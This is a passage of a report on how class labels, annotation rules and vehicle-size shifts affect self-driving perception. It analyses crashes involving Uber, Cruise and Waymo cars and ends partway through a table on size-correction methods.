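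InfraParis has an even broader "rider" class, for anyone who uses a device to travel. It includes people on horses, in wheelchairs, in road-cleaning cars and in open-top cars. People inside ordinary cars count as part of the "car", so, read literally, the label for a convertible's driver depends on whether the roof is open.

Most datasets have a catch-all class for unusual machines. *BMD-45* (2026), another Indian dataset, has 14 vehicle classes, including an "Other" class for agricultural, specialised and unconventional designs. *SemanticKITTI* reports that its fallback classes made labelling simpler and might make it easier to separate their contents later. A catch-all is much better than no label, because the detector is then trained to treat a strange machine as an object. However, it learns the same label for a tractor and a road roller, so a planner that relies on the label can't predict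 how either will move.

*BadODD* (2024), a dataset from Bangladesh, defines classes by number of wheels, power source and size rather than by vehicle type. It points out that if classes are named after types, someone has to add a class whenever manufacturers produce a new type, and claims that its own scheme solves this problem.

BadODD defines its vehicle classes by combining properties such as wheel count and fuel, but these fixed classes can still go out of date. Its definition of a car specifies four wheels and fossil fuel, which excludes battery-powered cars if read literally. Its definition of a truck specifies four or eight wheels, which excludes six-wheeled trucks. Recording each property separately would be more flexible, because annotators could describe a new combination before it had a name.

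### Five objects under two sets of classes

The table below applies the class names from nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset to five objects. "Open" means that the names are too vague to assign a class, and a question mark means that the class shown is the most likely one but uncertain. An aerial work platform is a machine that lifts workers in a basket.

| | nuScenes labels | nuScenes detection task | Waymo boxes | Waymo lidar points | Waymo camera pixels |
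|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus | bendy bus | bus | vehicle | bus | bus |
| Car with trailer | car, trailer | car, trailer | vehicle; trailer open | car, other vehicle? | car, trailer |
| E-scooter with rider | personal mobility | ignored | open | open | open |
| Delivery robot | open | open | open | open | dynamic? |
| Aerial work platform | construction vehicle? | construction vehicle? | vehicle? | other vehicle? | other large vehicle? |

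*nuScenes* and Waymo's *FAQ* note that both projects also publish longer instructions for annotators, which may settle some of the open cells. The class names leave it unclear whether an aerial work platform counts as a construction vehicle when its crew is changing a street lamp.

It's hard to find out how often annotators disagree about such cases. Fong and colleagues write that quality assurance is rarely discussed for driving datasets, partly because the outside companies that label the data keep their procedures private. Scale AI labelled nuScenes and used several rounds of checks, which remain undocumented. Users receive one final label per object, so they can't calculate the disagreement statistic that Czarnecki and Salay proposed.

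Careful annotation projects still make mistakes that need correcting, as nuScenes and Waymo show, though neither example gives an error rate. The nuScenes team reviewed the class and size of every tracked object and made videos of each scene with the boxes drawn on, which revealed several missing annotations. It also looked for objects of unusual size and found that construction vehicles were the most irregular. Waymo was still correcting labels in March 2024, when it improved the segmentation labels "especially for the class of motorcyclist".

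### How the rules get into a detector

A detector trained on boxes that include the rider will include the rider in the boxes it draws, and a more accurate network will only match that convention more closely.

Labelling rules can also carry over to data that nobody labelled by hand. Waymo's Motion Dataset, which researchers use to train prediction software, has 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each. A model trained on the Perception Dataset generated the dataset's boxes, so they have the same broad vehicle class. Because this class doesn't separate buses from other vehicles, a predictor trained on the boxes has to infer from a long object's size and movement that it is a bus and may stop every few hundred metres.

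Annotators' assumptions also get into the data. For distant objects in nuScenes, which had no lidar data, Fong and colleagues took the width from the camera and the distance from the radar. They often couldn't see the length, so they used the typical length for that type of vehicle. This is sensible for ordinary traffic, but an unusually long van will be labeled with an ordinary length, and the detector will learn to repeat the error.

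### When a missing label means "background"

Joseph and colleagues explained that training treats a detector's box around an unlabelled object as a mistake. An object can lack a label because no class covers it, an annotator missed it, or the dataset's designers deliberately deleted the label.

nuScenes has an example of deliberate deletion. Its makers discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, because such objects are probably hidden or far away. This makes sense for a lidar detector, which has no data about the object to learn from. But a distant truck may still be visible in the camera image, and a detector that uses only cameras would then learn to ignore it.

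Developers can prevent this by excluding the affected data from training. nuScenes annotators mark a bicycle rack as a whole and don't label the individual bicycles in it. When the nuScenes team trained PointPillars, a lidar detector, they removed all lidar points inside bicycle racks. This kept the network from learning that the unlabeled bicycles were background, though it also meant the network learned nothing about bicycles in racks.

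Waymo marks "No Label Zones", such as the opposite side of a highway, and flags every lidar point that falls inside one. Its scoring code also checks whether a detection overlaps a zone. These measures only work for gaps in the labels that people know about, so if an annotator overlooks an e-scooter in the middle of the street, nobody will draw a zone around it.

The classes that the nuScenes detection task drops are easier to deal with because the full dataset still has their labels. A developer can use those labels to exclude e-scooters from training, or restore the class and train on it. But the dataset has only 395 boxes for personal mobility, compared with 493,322 for cars, so restoring the class probably won't produce a reliable e-scooter detector.

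### What a benchmark score leaves out

A detector can miss every ambulance without lowering its score on the nuScenes detection benchmark. Merging classes can also hide failures, though less obviously. The benchmark puts all buses in one class, but the full dataset has 1,820 boxes for articulated buses and 14,501 for rigid ones. If a test set had the same mix, a detector that found every rigid bus but no articulated ones would still find 89 per cent of all buses.

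Separate classes make it possible to see which kinds of vehicle a detector handles badly. In the 2020 nuScenes results, PointPillars had an AP of 68.4 for cars but only 4.1 for construction vehicles. MonoDIS, a camera detector, had 47.8 and 7.4. Current detectors score higher overall, but a single broad class can hide this kind of gap. If nuScenes's cars, trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles were combined into one class, construction vehicles would make up about 2.3 per cent of it, going by the counts in the data card and on Scale's page about the dataset. A detector could miss all of them and still find nearly 98 per cent of the objects in that class.

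Researchers can also hide weaknesses by choosing which results to report. KITTI has a separate leaderboard for each class and grades objects as easy, medium or hard. According to Fong and colleagues, most papers compare results only for cars of medium difficulty. More than a decade of progress on the car leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that detectors have improved at finding trucks or trams.

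A detector's score for a single class depends on which objects count. PointPillars had an AP of only about 1 for bicycles, but this rose to 30 when the nuScenes paper counted only bicycles and detections on roads and pavements. The paper suggests this is because bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked and partly hidden. The higher figure may be more informative for a car that needs to avoid moving cyclists, though neither figure measures performance on moving cyclists alone.

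### Combining datasets that disagree

A developer can add a second dataset to fill a gap in the first, such as a lack of articulated buses, but has to reconcile their classes before training on both. One option is to map every dataset's classes onto a shared list, which tools such as py123d do automatically. For example, py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset* page includes a function that converts Waymo's box types to a default set. A program can easily relabel nuScenes's "rigid bus" as "vehicle", but it would need more information to tell which of Waymo's "vehicle" boxes contain rigid buses.

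Recovering a lost distinction between vehicle types requires new labels. For ROAD-Waymo, released in 2023, researchers at Oxford Brookes University added types such as "large vehicle" to Waymo's recordings, according to Waymo's download page.

Matching classes by name is also risky. In *Mixed Signals* (2025), "Electric Vehicle" means a small, golf-cart-like vehicle that the researchers used to collect data. A program that matched it with battery-powered cars would mislabel both. The same dataset puts "motorized bikes" under motorcycles but "motorized bicycles or electric bikes" under bicycles, so a careful person may not know where to put an electric cargo bike.

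If a developer combines a dataset that labels e-scooters with one that doesn't, training rewards the detector for finding an e-scooter in scenes from the first and penalises it for finding one in scenes from the second. The developer could stop penalising e-scooter detections in the second dataset, or pay annotators to add the missing labels. Adding more recordings from the second dataset without either fix would make the problem worse.

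Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) call this kind of problem annotation bias in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of how detectors cope with data from new settings. It arises when the original labels are incomplete, contain errors or follow different rules, for example about how tightly to draw a box or how finely to divide the classes. They list it as one of five causes of domain shift, the difference between a detector's training data and the data it processes in use, and say that formal definitions of domain shift often leave it out.

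Deshmukh and colleagues are mainly concerned about self-training, in which a detector labels new recordings and then learns from its own labels. Companies expanding to another city may want to use it to avoid the cost of manual annotation. But Deshmukh and colleagues warn that the new labels inherit the bias in the old ones and can amplify it. If annotators in the first city skipped e-scooters, the detector will label few or none in the second. The next round of training then adds thousands of street scenes in which e-scooters count as background, and the detector may become even less likely to detect them.

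## Which road crashes involved a misread vehicle?

In four well-documented crashes from 2018 to 2024, the self-driving car detected the object before hitting it. Most of the trouble came afterwards, when the software had to predict where the object would go. If training teaches a detector to ignore whatever the annotators left out, cars should sometimes hit objects they never detected, but none of these four crashes happened that way.

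The evidence for these cases is uneven. Federal investigators reconstructed the crash in Tempe, Arizona, from the car's recordings, but the accounts of the other three come mostly from the companies that operated the cars.

### Tempe, 2018: a class that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of how the software classified the woman and where it expected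 her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
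| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The car first detected the woman from roughly 110 metres away, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. The class determined the object's goal. For example, the software generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The woman's earlier positions would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane, which could have corrected a wrong goal. But the software discarded an object's earlier positions each time its class changed.

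Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that someone would cross only from their observed velocity, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to pass to the right of the woman, but 0.3 seconds later it no longer could. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and restricted how abruptly it could build up. If avoiding a collision required harder or more abrupt braking than these limits allowed, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown,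 because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour (63 kilometres an hour).

Within Uber's limits, a stop from 44 miles an hour takes about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking a little over two seconds before the impact. At 2.5 seconds before the impact, the software still predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane. A correct prediction at that moment would have left just enough time to stop.

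The misreading was one of several failures. The operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and found that the company had removed a layer of protection by switching off the Volvo's own automatic braking during tests.

Afterwards, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash, and kept the Volvo's braking system switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian from 88 metres away and stopped the car in time. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the changes work, because the engineers already knew what the woman would do.

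Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. More driving data would not have helped as long as the prediction software did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses the Tempe crash to argue that developers need testable rules for how perception behaves over time. Standard evaluations mainly check one frame at a time. One of the paper's example rules requires the software to give a new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. A program can check this on a recording without knowing the object's true class. In a test on a KITTI sequence, a detector broke the rule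 by changing a cyclist's label to pedestrian.

Uber's software would clearly have failed this test. But software that classified the woman as a vehicle throughout would have passed, so a stable classification isn't necessarily safe. Keeping the earlier positions addresses the danger more directly, because it makes a wrong or unstable label less harmful.

### San Francisco, 2023: a bus that bends

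On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. The car's software had recognised the bus correctly, and this contributed to the crash. Claims Journal (2023), citing Cruise's report to California, places the crash on Haight Street. The bus had pulled out from a stop in front of the car and then slowed down. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 miles an hour. Nobody was hurt. Cruise called the damage to its car minor, while Claims Journal called it moderate.

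The car first detected both halves of the bus, but as the bus pulled out, its rear half hid the front half. The software had identified the bus as one that could bend, so it predicted that the rear would follow the front, as it normally would. With the front hidden, the software predicted that the front would keep moving, and therefore that the rear would too, even though the rear was in plain view and slowing down.

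A simpler system that treated the rear half as a separate object might have braked in time. Modelling the joint still makes sense, because the rear of a turning bus follows the front. But Cruise mistakenly let a prediction about the hidden part of the bus override a measurement of the visible part.

Cruise responded with a safety recall, a formal correction of a defect filed with the regulator. For a robotaxi company, this usually means a software update. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the defect affected 300 driving systems, and an update on 25 March, two days after the crash, fixed it. Cruise told NHTSA that the problem would not recur but did not describe what it had changed. It decided to file the report on 29 March and submitted it on 3 April.

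The filing also traces the fault to a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. Articulated buses had not changed, and Cruise's cars encountered them every day, but the release introduced a new way of misjudging them. A developer therefore needs to retest its software on familiar vehicles after each update, as well as looking out for unfamiliar ones.

Cruise argued that the problem was exceptionally rare, partly because its cars had driven over a million driverless miles without another such collision. However, any miles driven before 12 January are irrelevant, because the software didn't have the fault yet. Cruise's simulations are better evidence. They suggested a collision was very unlikely even in similar conditions, because it depended on the positions of both vehicles, the car's speed and exactly when the bus slowed down.

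### Phoenix, 2023: one pickup, two collisions

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, a few minutes apart. A tow truck was driving straight ahead in the center turn lane, pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, so that it stuck out into the traffic lane on the right. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane touched the pickup with its left front corner. The tow truck drove on, and a second Waymo car then hit the pickup. Neither car had a rider, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

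Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the towed pickup's unusual angle to its front wheels, which were turned to one side. The pickup was facing backwards, so these wheels were at the rear. They kept pushing it sideways, so it never lined up behind the tow truck as a trailer would. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo blames this "persistent orientation mismatch" for its software's wrong prediction of the pickup's movement.

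Waymo hasn't published the path its software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line and clear the lane, or it may have treated the pickup as an ordinary vehicle driving in the direction it faced, which would be a quite different error. Waymo doesn't report a missed detection or a wrong class in either document, so the collisions belong with the prediction failures, though that classification relies solely on the company's account.

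The update reached all 444 affected driving systems between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. The safety recall followed in February. Waymo's form is marked as submitted on 16 February, but NHTSA (2024) dates the report 13 February. The form also says Waymo decided to file on 7 February 2023, ten months before the collisions, which is evidently an error for 2024.

Waymo describes this kind of towing arrangement as exceptionally rare, which may well be true, since both collisions involved the same pickup. But the second collision shows a risk of running the same software in many cars, which are more likely to all misjudge a strange object in the same way than human drivers are. A single oddly towed vehicle can therefore endanger every car in the fleet that comes up behind it until the company intervenes.

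### Los Angeles, 2024: correctly identified and still hit

On 27 December 2024, a Waymo car turning right hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot. *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (TechCrunch, 2024) describes a video of the crash. The robot crosses a street in West Hollywood at night, reaches the kerb, backs up a little and heads for the ramp, and then the car hits it.

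Waymo's *Report 30270-9560* (2025), a crash report to NHTSA, probably covers the same event. The public copy omits the day and the robot's maker, but the month, city, manoeuvre and speed all match. According to the report, the car had a green light and the robot was crossing against a red hand signal. The robot stopped in the far left lane of the street the car was turning into. The car began turning into the far right lane, and the robot then started moving again. A Waymo spokesperson gave TechCrunch a slightly different account, in which the robot had paused at the kerb. Waymo's report also lists damage to both machines, whereas TechCrunch reported that neither was damaged.

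The spokesperson said that the software had correctly classified the robot as an inanimate object, and that the car braked hard before touching it at 4 miles an hour. Waymo programs its cars to take more care around children and pedestrians.

The label "inanimate" is accurate but leaves out the most important property, that the robot could move by itself. Unlike a bin, which will probably stay where it is, a stationary delivery robot may set off again at any moment. A human supervisor was controlling this one remotely, so even a perfect model of its software might not have predicted the restart.

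Waymo hasn't said whether its software considered that possibility. If it didn't, this crash also involved a failure of prediction. Otherwise, the planner may have accepted a risk it wouldn't have taken with a person standing in the same place. TechCrunch reported that the two companies were in touch about avoiding similar problems, but mentioned no change to Waymo's software.

### Which step failed?

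| | Detected? | Class | Predicted movement | What the car did | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | yes | wrong and unstable | wrong | no emergency braking | new prediction and braking rules |
| San Francisco | yes | correct | wrong | braked too late | update within two days |
| Phoenix | yes | no error reported | wrong | two cars hit the pickup | update from 20 December |
| Los Angeles | yes | correct, according to Waymo | not published | braked hard, hit at 4 mph | none reported |

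None of the four crashes was simply a failure to detect an object. Only Tempe clearly involved a misclassification, which contributed to the crash by making the car's predictions wrong. San Francisco and Phoenix were prediction failures. Los Angeles is the only case in which, according to Waymo, the car correctly identified the object and still hit it.

Detection benchmarks, which developers use to measure progress, would have counted the Cruise car's perception of the bus as a success, since it detected the bus and classified it correctly. Thousands more labelled pictures of articulated buses would probably not have prevented the crash. In both Tempe and San Francisco, the software measured the object's motion but discarded or overrode those measurements because of assumptions tied to the object's class. This is one reason for interest in systems that avoid occupied space without classifying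 what occupies it.

Still, four cases can't show what proportion of failures happen at each step, and three of them became public in detail because a company chose to explain itself. Uber's and Waymo's cars had lidar, which measures an object's surface even if the software can't name it, so a fleet that relies on cameras, such as Tesla's, might more often fail to detect an object at all.

### School buses: recognition or behaviour?

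Waymo's 2025 safety recall over school buses is harder to classify, because a car can recognise a school bus and still break the law around it. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. To obey, a car has to detect the bus, notice the lights or the arm, apply the rule, and stay stopped until the signals end, and a failure at any of these steps could look the same to a bystander.

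NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to "stop and remain stopped" for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. In a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency says it is examining how the cars perform around stopped school buses and whether they can follow the traffic laws that apply. The investigation is therefore mainly about the cars' behaviour, but the cause could still be a perception error.

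The car's internal records could show whether perception or planning failed. If they list a bus with its stop arm out and a planned path past it, the planner failed. If they list a bus but no stop arm, perception missed a detail that a bounding box and class label don't capture. If they list no bus, the car failed to detect it. A car that stopped and then drove on had presumably detected something, though it may have stopped for a reason other than the bus.

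School buses are common on American roads, so this safety recall is not good evidence that self-driving cars struggle with new kinds of vehicle. A school bus is difficult because the rules for passing it can change within seconds while its shape stays almost the same. A new class label for school buses would help only if the software also tracked their signals and linked them to those rules.

### How common are these crashes?

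Waymo's safety recalls in 2026 concerned flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed lanes and directions from police. None concerned an unfamiliar vehicle. This suggests that unusual vehicles are not currently the main source of defects that Waymo acknowledges. But recalls are a poor measure of how often a problem occurs, because one filing may cover a single crash or a fault that affected thousands of trips.

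Uber's record before the Tempe crash is a rare complete list of incidents, though it is small and old. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves from September 2016 to March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. In two more, a pedestrian vandalised a stationary car, and in another, an operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked one. Only the remaining crash resembles a case of misreading an object. A car struck a bent bollard that leaned into its lane from the bicycle lane, but the NTSB's summary doesn't establish whether the software missed the bollard or misjudged its position.

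A rate per mile would be more useful, but there are too few collisions to estimate one precisely. When Waymo announced its safety recall over the towed pickup, its cars had driven just over 10 million miles without a human driver. The two collisions involved the same pickup, so counting them as one event gives a rate of about one in 10 million miles. With only one event, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 400 million miles to one in 1.8 million. The estimate also includes only collisions with strange vehicles, and only those that Waymo made public.

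NHTSA (2026) estimates that 3,067 vehicles now have Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, nearly seven times the number in the pickup filing. If each car encounters strange vehicles as often as before, the fleet now encounters them about seven times as often. A shared fault would also affect more cars before an update reached them.

NHTSA opened the investigation that gave this estimate after a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child was crossing the street away from an intersection, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The cause was still under investigation when the NTSB released this preliminary account in March. The crash shows that familiar road users can also be involved in serious crashes, so a developer shouldn't assume that rare vehicles deserve most of its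 attention.

Crash reports from 2025 and 2026 mention less typical vehicles, but they rarely show whether the car misread them. In Waymo's *Report 30270-13322*, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped to yield to someone on an electric bicycle in December 2025, and the two collided while the car was stopped. The car had evidently noticed the cyclist, so this looks like a poor example of a recognition failure. In Waymo's *Report 30270-13999* (2026), a car in San Francisco pulled out from a stop sign in February 2026 and, moving at 7 miles an hour, collided with a heavy truck. The truck's involvement doesn't imply that the software misjudged its class, size or movement.

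Such crashes are also hard to search for, because crash reports, like driving datasets, group unusual vehicles into broad classes. In the report on the delivery robot, the field for what the car hit contains only "Other, see Narrative". The report on the electric bicycle describes the other party as a "cyclist". Anyone who wants to count crashes with delivery robots or cargo bikes has to read the descriptions one by one, and even those may not mention the kind of machine.

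California's Department of Motor Vehicles had received 915 collision reports about self-driving cars by 9 January 2026 (California DMV, 2026). Companies that test such cars in the state must report any collision that causes damage, injury or death. The state's total doesn't separate crashes in which the software misread something from those in which a human driver ran into a stationary robotaxi. The federal regulator, NHTSA, at first required companies to report any physical contact, but since June 2025 it has set minimum thresholds, so a light touch like the one in Los Angeles might no longer be reported. A fall in reported crashes after that date could reflect the new rule instead of better driving.

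Most public crash reports also omit what the software perceived. In its report on the delivery robot, Waymo gave the signals, lanes and speed, but not the class its software had assigned to the robot. The class became public only because a journalist asked. The companies write the descriptions themselves, and the public copies leave out streets and exact dates, so they are hard to compare with video or witness accounts.

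Crash reports also leave out near misses and other incidents without a collision, which is an even bigger gap. A car may classify a cargo tricycle as a pedestrian, predict the wrong path and still pass safely because the tricycle happens to turn away. It may also brake hard for something harmless, or stop and wait for remote help. Records of these incidents would give far more examples than crashes do of how the software handles unfamiliar vehicles. If the pickup in Phoenix had stuck out a little less into the next lane, both Waymo cars might have made the same wrong prediction and driven past without touching it, and Waymo would have had no collision to report.

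## What happens when vehicles grow or shrink?

### How much have cars grown?

New cars in Europe have grown in every dimension since 2000. T&E and Clean Cities' *Ever-bigger?* (2026) gives these averages for the cars sold each year, with a projection for 2040:

| | Length (m) | Width (m) | Height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.09 | 1.69 | 1.44 |
| 2015 | 4.24 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 2025 | 4.38 | 1.82 | 1.57 |
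| 2040, if the trend continues | 4.56 | 1.90 | 1.63 |

T&E (Transport & Environment) and Clean Cities campaign for limits on car size, so they have an interest in the result. The car widths they report are close to those in newmobility.news' *T&E* (2024), which gives 1.705 metres for 2001 and 1.802 metres for 2020. But that article also covers T&E's research, so it may not be an independent check.

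In a second scenario, T&E and Clean Cities assume that taxes and regulations favour smaller cars, and the average length falls back to 4.25 metres by 2040.

Figures for the United States are less useful for this purpose. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Highlights of the Automotive Trends Report* says that the average weight and footprint of new vehicles have generally increased in recent years. Footprint is the distance between the axles multiplied by the average distance between the left and right wheels, and 32cars.ru's *GM's pickup trucks are the largest in the US, says EPA report* puts the average for 2024 models at 4.76 square metres. This measure leaves out everything beyond the wheels, including the bumpers, so it cannot be converted into the length and width that a detector has to estimate.

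The European Transport Safety Council's *Two new studies underline road safety risk of ever-larger cars* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that 39 per cent of American vehicles are tall enough to knock a man of average height to the pavement instead of carrying him onto the bonnet, up from 29 per cent in 2002.

Average vehicle size can rise because models grow or because buyers switch to bigger ones. The Volkswagen Golf, for example, grew from 1.61 metres wide in 1974 to 1.79 metres in 2019, according to newmobility.news. The EPA also reports a continuing shift towards SUVs. If buyers switch, old recordings contain some of the larger cars but too few of them, whereas there may be no examples of models that have grown larger than anything on the road when the recordings were made.

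### Why does a detector have to estimate size?

A lidar pulse usually stops at the first solid surface it hits, so when a self-driving car follows another vehicle, its lidar measures the rear and perhaps one side, but not the front. The training labels still cover the whole vehicle, and the loss function penalises a box of the wrong length. Training therefore pushes the network to predict the typical length of vehicles in the training data that looked similar from behind.

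*CornerPoint3D* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an ill-posed problem because the sensor data don't contain enough information to determine the answer. The estimate is usually good as long as the vehicles the car encounters resemble those in the training data.

Cameras have a further difficulty, which *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Kumar, 2025) calls scale-depth ambiguity. An object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance, so a small car nearby and a large car further away can appear equally tall. Suppose a detector has learned that cars are 1.75 metres tall and judges distance from height alone. It will place a 1.49-metre-tall car that is 40 metres away at 47 metres. If it had learned a height of 1.49 metres instead, it would place a 1.75-metre-tall car that is 40 metres away at 34 metres.

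Real detectors can use other clues, such as where the wheels touch the road, so their errors should be smaller than this. For a camera, a vehicle smaller than expected is more dangerous than one larger than expected, because the car overestimates how much room it has to brake.

Large vehicles can also be hard to detect when they aren't new. Kumar found that camera-based detectors perform poorly on large objects even when the training data are nearly balanced between large and small ones. Kumar attributes this to the usual loss functions for distance, which are more sensitive to noise when the object is large. The proposed method first marks the area each object occupies as seen from above, a step the network learns with a loss based on overlap. This improved detection of large objects in particular. If Kumar is right about the cause, developers can't rely only on extra recordings of trucks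 and buses to fix the problem.

### Trained in Germany, tested in America

The main evidence that size matters comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*. They trained two lidar detectors, PointRCNN and PIXOR, on each of five datasets and tested them on all five. The datasets were KITTI, from Karlsruhe in Germany; nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore; and Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo, from American cities. The tests covered only cars within 70 metres in the front view and used an IoU threshold of 0.7.

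PointRCNN did well on Waymo's recordings when it had trained on other Waymo recordings. For easy cases, meaning unobstructed cars within 30 metres, its average precision was 90.1 when the researchers compared boxes from above and 85.3 when they compared them in three dimensions. The same detector trained on KITTI scored only 45.2 and 11.9. (The paper's text describes the 45.2 as a score for moderate cases, but its table lists it under easy ones and gives 43.9 for moderate.)

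The drop was just as severe in the other direction. On KITTI, a detector trained on Waymo scored 51.9 when judged from above and 13.1 in three dimensions, while one trained on KITTI scored 88.0 and 82.5. Wang and colleagues judged PIXOR only from above. On Waymo, it scored 87.2 when trained on Waymo and 28.3 when trained on KITTI.

Detectors usually lost much less accuracy when moved between American datasets. PointRCNN trained on Waymo scored 87.9 and 74.5 on Lyft, moderately below the 90.2 and 87.3 of a detector trained on Lyft itself. This suggests that something about the country matters, but it could be the roads or the weather as much as the cars. The datasets also come from different lidars, and Waymo has about ten times as many points per car as nuScenes.

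### Found, but with the wrong size

A detector can fail to meet an IoU threshold of 0.7 because it missed the car or because it drew a poor box around it. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold on KITTI. The scores of detectors trained elsewhere rose at once, and below an IoU of about 0.4 they roughly matched those of the detector trained on KITTI. The detectors trained elsewhere had found the cars but drawn their boxes inaccurately.

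A detected box can have the wrong position, heading or size. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers took every detection that overlapped a real car by more than 0.2 and gave it that car's true dimensions, keeping its heading and the centre of its base unchanged. For the detector trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, this raised the three-dimensional score on easy cases from 11.9 to 77.1. The score for boxes viewed from above reached 90.3, about the same as that of the detector trained on Waymo.

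Errors in predicted size also reflect the training data. When Wang and colleagues tested a Waymo-trained detector on KITTI, it tended to predict box sizes common in Waymo, even though the cars in KITTI, which was recorded in Germany, were smaller. The average car box measures 3.89 by 1.62 by 1.53 metres in KITTI and 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 metres in Waymo. If the average KITTI box sits entirely inside the average Waymo box, the IoU is only 0.53 in three dimensions and 0.62 from above. A detector that predicted the average KITTI box would therefore fail on an average Waymo car.

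Using the cars' true sizes, with no other correction, recovered most of the score lost between KITTI and Waymo, which is strong evidence that size was the main problem there. Lidar patterns do identify a dataset more reliably than sizes do. A network that Wang and colleagues trained to identify the dataset from the lidar points on a car was almost always right, whereas box dimensions mainly distinguished KITTI from the others. But this doesn't show that the differences in lidar patterns hurt detection more.

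Differences in vehicle size didn't explain the whole problem for every pair of datasets. On nuScenes, whose lidar gives far fewer points, using true sizes raised the KITTI-trained detector's 3D score only from 13.3 to 33.5.

### A correct car that counts as a miss

Ordinary differences in car size quickly use up the permitted error. In four years of sales data collected by Wang and colleagues, the average car sold was 4.40 metres long, 1.79 wide and 1.49 tall in Germany, and 5.15 long, 1.93 wide and 1.75 tall in the United States.

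Suppose a detector draws the German box entirely inside the American car. The overlap is then the German box itself, and the total they cover together is the American one:

- From above, the areas are 7.88 and 9.94 square metres, so the IoU is 0.79.
- In three dimensions, the volumes are 11.74 and 17.39 cubic metres, so the IoU is 0.67.

The detector has found the car and got only its size wrong. The detection counts as correct when the boxes are compared from above, but as a miss when they are compared in three dimensions. If the two boxes share a centre, the German box is 37.5 centimetres short at each end and 7 centimetres short on each side.

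Cars have grown more slowly in Europe. A box with the average dimensions of a new car in 2000, placed inside the average new car of 2025, has an IoU of 0.80 in three dimensions and 0.87 from above. With the average new car projected for 2040, the three-dimensional IoU falls to 0.70, almost exactly the threshold. Errors in the position and heading of real boxes lower the IoU further, and about half of new cars are larger than the average.

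### Three ways to correct the size

If a detector finds cars but estimates their size badly, a developer may not need to retrain it from scratch. Wang and colleagues tested three less demanding corrections. The first two need only the average size of cars in the new location.

The simplest correction is output transformation. The developer subtracts the average vehicle dimensions in the training data from those in the new place, and adds the difference to every box the detector draws. For a detector trained on KITTI and used on Waymo, this adds 91 centimetres to the length, 49 to the width and 26 to the height.

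Statistical normalization adjusts the training data for the difference in average car size between two places. If cars are larger in the new place, a program enlarges every labelled car box in the old recordings by that difference, stretches the lidar points inside to fit, and pastes them back into the scene. A German car 3.6 metres long, for example, becomes 4.51 metres long. The developer then trains the existing detector a little further on these altered scenes, so no one has to label anything in the new place.

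The remaining correction, few-shot fine-tuning, does need new labels. The developer trains the existing detector further on a handful of labelled scenes from the new place. Wang and colleagues used ten scenes and averaged the results over five attempts.

These are PointRCNN's scores on easy cases, first from above and then in three dimensions:

| | KITTI-trained, tested on Waymo | Waymo-trained, tested on KITTI |
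|---|---|---|
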